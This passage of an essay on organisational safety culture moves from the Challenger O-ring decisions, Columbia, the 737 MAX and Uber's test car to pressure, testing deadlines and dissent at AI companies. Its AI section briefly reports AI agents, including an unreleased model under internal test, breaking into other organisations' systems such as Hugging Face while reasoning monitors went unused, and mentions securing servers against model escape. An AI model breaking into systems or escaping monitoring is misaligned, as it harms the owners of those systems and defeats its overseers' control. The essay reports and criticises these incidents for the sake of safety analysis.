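| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the backup had lost 0.032 | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for each later flight |
| October 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two joints between cases | Did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |

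The decision in 1984 left a margin of about 5% between the worst predicted damage and the damage a ring had survived. The prediction also assumed that the first ring would seal. When one failed to seal in April 1985, it lost nearly twice as much material as the predicted maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, suggested to Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this cast doubt on the predictions for the other joints too. Mulloy replied that engineers had blamed the leak test done before launch. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that could not seal, so they had doubled the test pressure.

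But the leak test itself caused damage. It blew holes in the putty, and the holes then let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in two steps, the share of flights with trouble in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about this and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, because the moving metal could leave the second ring loose. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two years later, managers were still telling their superiors that the backup ring made the damage acceptable.

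By then, some of Thiokol's engineers were badly worried. Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a seal failure between the cases would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments kept delaying the small team working on the seals. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who had written the internal request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Five days before Challenger's launch, the system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called this a clerical error.

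### The teleconference on the eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site could drop to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and the leak past them had been the worst yet.

Boisjoly worried that the cold would make the rubber ring seal too slowly. The ring has to spring into the gap as the metal parts move apart, and cold rubber is stiff. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. For the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, the backup ring could still catch a leak, but its chances then fell and were slight after 0.33 seconds. If the cold slowed the first ring, it might fail when the backup was unlikely to work. In a test the previous summer, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the moving metal, one at 75°F had lost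 contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

That evening, in a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly could not give a number when pressed for one. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Witnesses remembered him asking whether he should wait until April, and he told the Presidential Commission that he might have used some of those words.

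Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the call to recommend launching. Lund later explained that his company was used to showing NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the joint would fail.

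Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report the matter to his own superiors. Four senior officials, including the manager of the Shuttle programme and the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him.

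### One in 100 or one in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, records very different estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at around one in 100, while managers' estimates were as low as one in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

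The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure on one mission in 300, and an independent consultant estimated one or two in 100. The manufacturer's engineers estimated one in 10,000, which was closer to the managers' estimate of one in 100,000.

NASA had better evidence. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below one in 100 but probably not to one in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was that high or that it ought to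 be.

The Shuttle's 24 successful flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate that the risk of losing a Shuttle was one in 100,000 per flight. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was nearly 100% on that estimate, but it was also 79% on the engineers' estimate of one in 100. A single accident was much stronger evidence for the engineers' figure. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22% on their estimate and about one in 4,000 on the managers'. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

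Feynman also objected to how officials reasoned about the rings. They claimed a safety factor of three because the damage had gone only a third as deep as a ring could survive. He compared this to a new bridge on which an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but it does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

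### Reckless managers or normal practice

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as finding that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The phrase covers two very different accusations, that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives or that they misjudged the danger.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted an example of an organisation that broke its own rules, and the Commission's report on the disaster seemed to describe one. But the original documents showed her that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. She called what had happened the normalization of deviance, in which people accept a warning sign because no harm followed last time, and each acceptance makes the next one easier.

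Managers who knowingly break a rule would probably hide it and avoid anyone who might stop them. But Marshall's managers told a top-level review in 1984 that they were accepting some erosion, and in August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a full history of the damage. NASA also stopped flights to repair other faults that it considered dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. On the night before the launch, Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol, which would be odd if he had wanted to launch whatever the risk.

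Other evidence fits less well. Officials processed the 1983 waiver outside the usual control board. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, but it did not report the one on the O-rings. An 18-page analysis of the cold launch in January 1985 had been cut to a single chart by the time it reached senior managers, and the chart left out temperature. These omissions may have been deliberate, but one would also expect them from people who sincerely thought the problem was minor. Glynn Lunney, who approved the waiver as head of the Shuttle programme, testified that he had expected the backup ring to work except in extreme cases.

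Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years in which NASA got used to erosion. It is less complete for the final night, because Boisjoly and Thompson did not think the danger was normal and told their managers so. The managers were wrong to demand proof of danger, but nothing in the record suggests that any of them privately expected the joint to fail.

### What people could have known beforehand

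Anyone who judges these managers knows how the flight ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, and those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than those who weren't. An investigator who reads Boisjoly's memo after the explosion may likewise overestimate how likely the explosion seemed beforehand.

The evidence on temperature shows how hard it is to correct for this. The managers had compared only the flights on which the rings were damaged, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern, but the Presidential Commission also included the undamaged flights. The joints between the cases were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven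 damaged ones would be about one in 300.

That figure makes the pattern look more obvious than it was. The Commission already suspected the cold, but an engineer in 1985 could also have looked for patterns in humidity, putty or leak-test pressure, and might have found one by chance. The nozzle joints were also often damaged in warm weather, which made the effect of cold harder to see. But Thiokol's engineers had suspected the cold before the launch, for physical reasons, and had a laboratory test to support their suspicion, so they only needed to add the undamaged flights to their chart.

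Boisjoly gave his warning and Thiokol made its 53°F recommendation before the launch, so hindsight cannot have shaped either. Hindsight can still affect which documents investigators notice, since memos that raised equal alarm about parts that never failed would attract little attention.

### Why the warnings lost their force

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains the accident by three factors that reinforced one another. One was the normalization of deviance, which she says the pattern of evidence encouraged. The signals were mixed, since three flights in a row had damage in 1984 but the next two had none, which suggested that the problem was under control. Some damage seemed unlikely to recur, such as that in January 1985, which Thiokol linked to a record change in Florida's temperature. By mid-1985, damage was so common that it looked like part of how the machine worked.

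Vaughan calls the next factor a culture of production. NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure money from Congress each year. It had declared the Shuttle "operational", as if it were an airliner, after only four test flights. Managers would halt flights for an obvious threat, but the schedule left no time to study a problem thoroughly if the Shuttle seemed to tolerate it.

Her third factor, "structural secrecy", means that an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, even if nobody is keeping secrets. Before each launch, Thiokol reported to Marshall, Marshall reported to the Shuttle programme, and the programme reported to headquarters. Each level depended on the one below for information and had less time for each problem. NASA's internal safety staff had too little money and independence to run their own tests, and an outside safety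 panel visited only occasionally.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The wing gave way during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Foam had been coming off for years without causing a disaster. "We were comfortable with it," the Shuttle programme's manager said a few days after the accident, holding up a piece of foam.

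The board that investigated the Columbia accident found all three of Vaughan's factors again. Engineers and managers had come to treat foam strikes as normal. Budget cuts and the schedule for building the International Space Station had kept up the pressure to fly. Engineers were worried about the strike while Columbia was still in orbit, but NASA's hierarchy stifled their concerns. The board also observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as Lund had in 1986.

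After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, recorded faults more carefully and brought astronauts into launch decisions. It also created a headquarters safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over other safety staff that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Later budget cuts reduced the safety workforce again, and each safe shuttle flight made the cuts seem reasonable.

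Columbia is a useful but not independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff, the board compared its evidence with her book, and both accidents happened at the same agency. She also points out that looking back from Columbia hides the mistakes that the earlier reforms prevented. NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

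The 737 MAX had no such history of tolerated damage before its first fatal crash, in October 2018, about 17 months after it began carrying passengers. A second crash followed in March 2019, and together they killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led MCAS, an automatic system, to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

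Cost and schedule explain much of this. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. Describing MCAS as a significant new system would have put that promise at risk.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, argues that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS. Boeing told regulators that a similar system had already worked on a military tanker. The comparison was misleading because the airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots.

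Delegated certification, which let Boeing employees do some of the FAA's checks, made the problem harder to catch. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Some of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew this, but the FAA did not hear of it. Unlike at NASA, where information was gradually lost as it moved up a single hierarchy, here it did not pass from the company to its regulator. Because Boeing was also under commercial pressure, we cannot tell from this case whether delegation would have been safe without it.

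### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator employed to watch the road had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their inattention, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

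Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice that the operator was distracted. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Uber could give reasons for some of these choices, such as the concern that two braking systems might interfere with each other, but together the choices left one person as the last protection against software still under test.

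People do that job badly because, as Kroll and colleagues explain, someone who is not in control of a machine becomes complacent and loses track of what is happening. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a larger system. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The operator's behaviour was still a cause of the death, but Uber had good reason to expect that some operator would eventually behave that way.

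### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody predicted, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. NASA's leak test is a modest example, since it was meant to check the seals but ended up exposing them to hot gas.

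Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, such as aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. In Kroll and colleagues' summary, these "high-reliability organisations" investigate small irregularities instead of getting used to them, value maintenance as much as innovation, and have people cross-check one another's work. After a failure, they try to improve the system before looking for someone to punish.

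Neither side can easily prove its case. Under Perrow's theory, a dangerous system can run safely for decades, so a good record does not refute it. The reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records, and some of these may have been lucky. Navies and power companies can also afford constant training and spare staff, which a company racing to release a product may not be willing to pay for.

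The accidents in this section give Perrow limited support. Engineers had identified the part that destroyed Challenger and described how it would fail. Boeing could have made MCAS compare two sensors, and Uber could have kept a second person in the car. Kroll and colleagues also argue that in most famous disasters people knew about the hazard beforehand and did not act on it. Perrow may be right about some accidents, but an organisation should not call an accident unavoidable if its own staff predicted it.

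### Safety climate and injuries

Researchers measure "safety climate" by asking employees questions such as whether their managers would stop work over a hazard, then comparing the answers with injury records. Meta-analyses, which combine many such studies, generally find that workplaces with a better climate have fewer injuries. The correlations mostly fall between about −0.1 and −0.4, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. A correlation of −0.3 means that climate accounts for about 9% of the differences in injuries between workplaces.

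Injuries may also worsen an organisation's safety climate, because people who have seen a colleague get hurt are likely to rate their employer's safety lower. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. Of the survey measures, employees' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries most consistently.

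These results are weak evidence about rare disasters. A factory may have dozens of cuts and falls a year, enough to compare it with other factories, but most organisations never have a catastrophe. The precautions also differ, since handrails and gloves prevent common injuries but will not stop an explosion. The injury record at BP's refinery in Texas City was improving before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its injury rate for a sign that the refinery's dangerous processes were under control.

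### Why culture needs authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave bidders about a month, over Christmas, to propose a plan for repairing its culture. It wanted results within six months and a transformed culture within three years. Vaughan finds this schedule ironic, because the plan was meant to cure an obsession with schedules. The winning contractor surveyed staff, 40% of whom replied, and then concentrated on teaching managers to listen and engineers to speak up. The programme did not address budgets, deadlines or the distribution of power.

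Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something an organisation can install. A good culture makes it easier to raise a concern, but what happens next depends on who has the authority to act and what the organisation rewards. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, since in experiments an assigned devil's advocate has had limited influence when the others knew it was a role. Kroll and colleagues want critics to have access to information, protection from retaliation and real power over decisions. They also want organisations to agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that staff do not have to win the same argument every time.

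Thiokol's engineers were allowed to speak. Hardy testified that nobody on the call was prevented from making a point, and Boisjoly agreed that he had been able to make his. A written rule against launching below 53°F would have helped them more than the chance to speak, because the launch director said he would have followed one. But even a written rule can fail if the wrong person controls the exceptions. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint in 1985 that was meant to stop flights until somebody had dealt with the O-rings, but he could also waive it, and he did so before every launch.

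## Pressure, resources and dissent inside AI companies

Nobody has opened up an AI company's records as fully as the Rogers Commission did NASA's, by publishing memos and questioning managers in public. Outsiders therefore have to infer how AI companies treat safety from leaked emails, surveys, public promises and accounts from former employees. Much of this evidence concerns OpenAI, but that is partly because so many of its current and former staff have talked to journalists, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's competitors are more careful.

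### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

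A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so the extra chance raises its expected value by about 0.009. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and its rival reasons the same way. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut are equal.

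The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, although both would have got 0.5 by staying at complete safety. For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the level at which they stop is:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for other cases give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Fully hostile (e = 1) | Half as hostile (e = 0.5) |
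|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer, but knowing each other's capabilities makes it more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams have this knowledge, the leader's safety level can be no higher than the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level can be at most 0.1, because at any higher level its rival would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. This result is uncomfortable for AI developers, who publish test scores with most releases and so know roughly how close their competitors are.

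More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster too. With five fully hostile teams and no information, the chance of disaster is 80%. The risk falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. Doubling μ to 2 would lead the two hostile teams in the example to choose complete safety.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the values of μ or e for real companies. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, and that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, customers may prefer a safer product, and a company that has an accident can lose business.

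Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a reason to think this helps only with some dangers. Markets and legal liability encourage a company to protect its customers, but they do less to prevent a catastrophe that mostly harms other people. Safety research also benefits competitors. If a new method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of four companies $4 million, none will pay for it alone, although together they would save $16 million. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his point about research doesn't depend on it.

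### How companies have behaved under competition

Some of the companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 resemble the model. Four leading developers weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases citing their competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then publicly endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would also support a pause. But they wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

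Other behaviour fits the model less well. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced AI systems while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic restricted access to an AI system when its own rules did not require it. One likely reason, which the model leaves out, is that a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect investigations, lawsuits and nervous customers. The pauses were also short, which fits the weaker claim that competition makes companies reluctant to accept a long delay alone.

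Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks the pressure is stronger than that. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. He had seen the company from the inside, but his claim is an opinion, and OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against it.

### Testing against a deadline

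In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

The reply is reasonable for tests a company has run many times, but automation is much less useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of. Outside evaluators have disclosed short testing periods, some under two working weeks, which support the newspaper's account but do not show how long OpenAI's own staff had to test.

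*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a September 2026 New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next, describes a more direct conflict between testing and deadlines. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

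OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and recognised "a need to move faster". He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

The newspaper saw messages containing the warnings, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The weakness they warned about turned out to matter, because OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the test that led to the breach. But executives at a large company receive many warnings, and it is not clear from the published account how many others they received that spring or how specific these two were.

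People outside the company had similar experiences. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a nonprofit reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Its researcher Patrick Wardle said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, after which they were responsive. Security researchers benefit from publicity, but their accounts are not biased by a quarrel with a former employer.

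Employees have complained about security at OpenAI since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to five people cited by NDTV. They took their complaints to top leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

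A company can also move quickly without neglecting safety. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 on good terms, described how a team of about 17 built its coding product Codex in seven weeks, often working until midnight. Mako's *לא ישנו 7 שבועות* ("Didn't sleep for seven weeks"), an Israeli report on his blog post, relays his view that the biggest myth about OpenAI is that it doesn't care about safety. He said most of the safety work concerned practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm and help with weapons, while fewer people studied long-term threats to humanity. He and the critics may be describing different parts of the company, because a company can work hard on harms its customers will notice while neglecting the security of its internal tests.

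Alan Chan of GovAI thinks those internal uses deserve more attention. He told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan suggested that too little red-teaming might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he did not say which ones. A release date gives a company a clear deadline for finishing its tests, but there may be no such deadline before its own staff start using a model.

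### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the total grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%.

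The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that the company had put products ahead of safety. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team later told Fortune that it never received the share of computing power it had been promised.

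OpenAI's promise of computing power to the team and the team's later end are both on record. OpenAI never published how much computing power the team received, so the claim that it broke the promise depends on accounts from people who worked there or knew the team. The claim is credible because several of them agree, and OpenAI could have refuted it by publishing the figure.

Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere, including Leike and Schulman, who both joined Anthropic.

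### Current spending on safety

Few figures show whether things have improved. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were in them.

In 2026, Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers to safety-related work. According to one of NDTV's sources, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve the security of its infrastructure. Both companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

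These large transfers must have delayed other work. But 150 engineers would be a much bigger commitment for a company with 1,000 than for one with 5,000, and a transfer made in an emergency may end when the emergency does. The engineers also can't replace the researchers who left in 2024, because securing servers makes it harder for a model to escape, while the superalignment team was supposed to find out how to make a model that would not try to escape.

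Computing power has the same problem. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, which happens to match the share promised in 2023. This is a real expense, but the computing power is used to supervise today's models rather than for research on later ones. A company could settle much of the argument by publishing, every year, the shares of its technical staff and computing power that it devotes to safety research.

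### What it costs to object

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even truthfully. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one that lasted for life, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a journalist about the terms. OpenAI then apologised, released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

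The agreements prove that the company had this power over people who left. It is much harder to find out how much criticism that power prevented, because anyone who stayed silent to protect their equity would also have kept quiet about the reason.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop clauses that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

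California's AI law now fills part of this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected employees who report a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

Company policies on reporting concerns have improved on paper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without management's approval. All three also protect employees who report a concern in good faith, even if it turns out to be mistaken. OpenAI publishes its policy and says it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except where both sides agree to one. Its confidentiality rules can still restrict what staff tell the public, though not what they tell regulators.

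However, OpenAI's policy, unlike those of the other two companies, did not protect former employees from retaliation. The policy also did not cover misleading statements to outsiders about what OpenAI's models can do. Meta keeps its full policy private, and the institute criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI has no written rule requiring it to tell the authorities if tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, so an employee might be the only person to do so.

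A policy against retaliation is also hard to enforce, because a company can usually give another reason for firing someone. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at the company, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said it was unrelated to his concerns, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Nothing published so far settles which account is right, and colleagues considering raising a concern cannot tell either.

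Employees are safer when they object in a large group. In July 2026 more than 1,100 signed a letter, compared with the 13 who signed one in 2024. No AI company could easily fire 1,100 skilled people, and that many signatures are better evidence of widespread concern than any single resignation. But signing a letter requires less sacrifice than resigning, so some of the signatories may not feel strongly.

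### Who leaves and who speaks

Former employees who speak publicly about an AI company are not a random sample of its staff. The angriest have the most reason to speak, while valuable shares or a confidentiality agreement give others reasons to stay quiet. Former employees' current work may also give them a stake in what they say. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, and French-Owen, who left to start another company, may want to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

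How much the number of critics matters depends on the claim. One honest witness with a copy of the email is enough to show that an executive ignored it. The claim that a company's culture is broken needs more support, because ten critics from a staff of 3,000 are only 0.3% of the people who could have an opinion.

Researchers' reasons for leaving AI companies vary more than headlines about an exodus suggest. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). She feared that the company would break its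 promises to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Her objection is serious, but it is not evidence about tests for dangerous abilities.

### Releasing first and repairing later

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an October essay in The Atlantic, he criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, and that such failures become less tolerable as models become more capable.

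Robinson wants AI companies to hire safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and to add enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace. According to CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

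The best argument for iterative deployment is that some faults appear only in use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. A company that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If customers have 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day, and the company can find and correct it. Testers also cannot predict everything people will do with a general-purpose product.

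Gradual release also gives everybody else time to adapt. Schools, banks and governments learned what chatbots could do while the models were still fairly weak. If developers had kept their work secret for five years and then released a far more capable model, nobody outside would have been prepared, and the developers would have had no experience of real misuse.

The argument works best when the harm is visible, limited and reversible. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users met most of these conditions. The argument would not help if a model had already taught someone to make a weapon. A developer that lets people download its model cannot withdraw it.

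Drug regulators monitor medicines after approval but still require trials first. Similarly, the faults in AI models that appear only in use are a good reason to release a model to a few people first and monitor it after release, but a poor reason to shorten the tests beforehand.

The industries Robinson admires also learned by trial and error, with disasters along the way. AI companies cannot copy all of their practices, because language models have no comparable failure records, but some would transfer easily, such as refusing to start a test until somebody has checked its safeguards.

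Robinson's criticism is strongest about work inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model in an internal test, so the need to learn from customers cannot excuse the weak monitoring. Fixing problems also depends on managers listening to the people who find them. Two OpenAI employees had reported a monitoring problem months earlier, but executives told them that the tests had to keep to the schedule.

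## Reckless creators in fiction compared with the record

A company that ignores its own staff's warnings reminds many people of an old story in which an ambitious inventor makes something dangerous and loses control of it. Three of the best-known versions are detailed enough to examine like real accidents, by asking what the creators tested, whom they consulted and what they ignored.

### Frankenstein and the skipped first trial

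In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein is a student at a German university who discovers how to bring dead matter to life. He builds his creature in a room at the top of his lodgings, stops writing to his family and tells none of his professors about the work.

Victor Frankenstein considers starting with something simpler than a human being, but early success has made him overconfident and he skips that step. He also makes the creature about eight feet tall, because working with tiny parts would have slowed him down. Its size later makes it almost impossible to fight, but Victor never thinks of the choice as a decision about safety.

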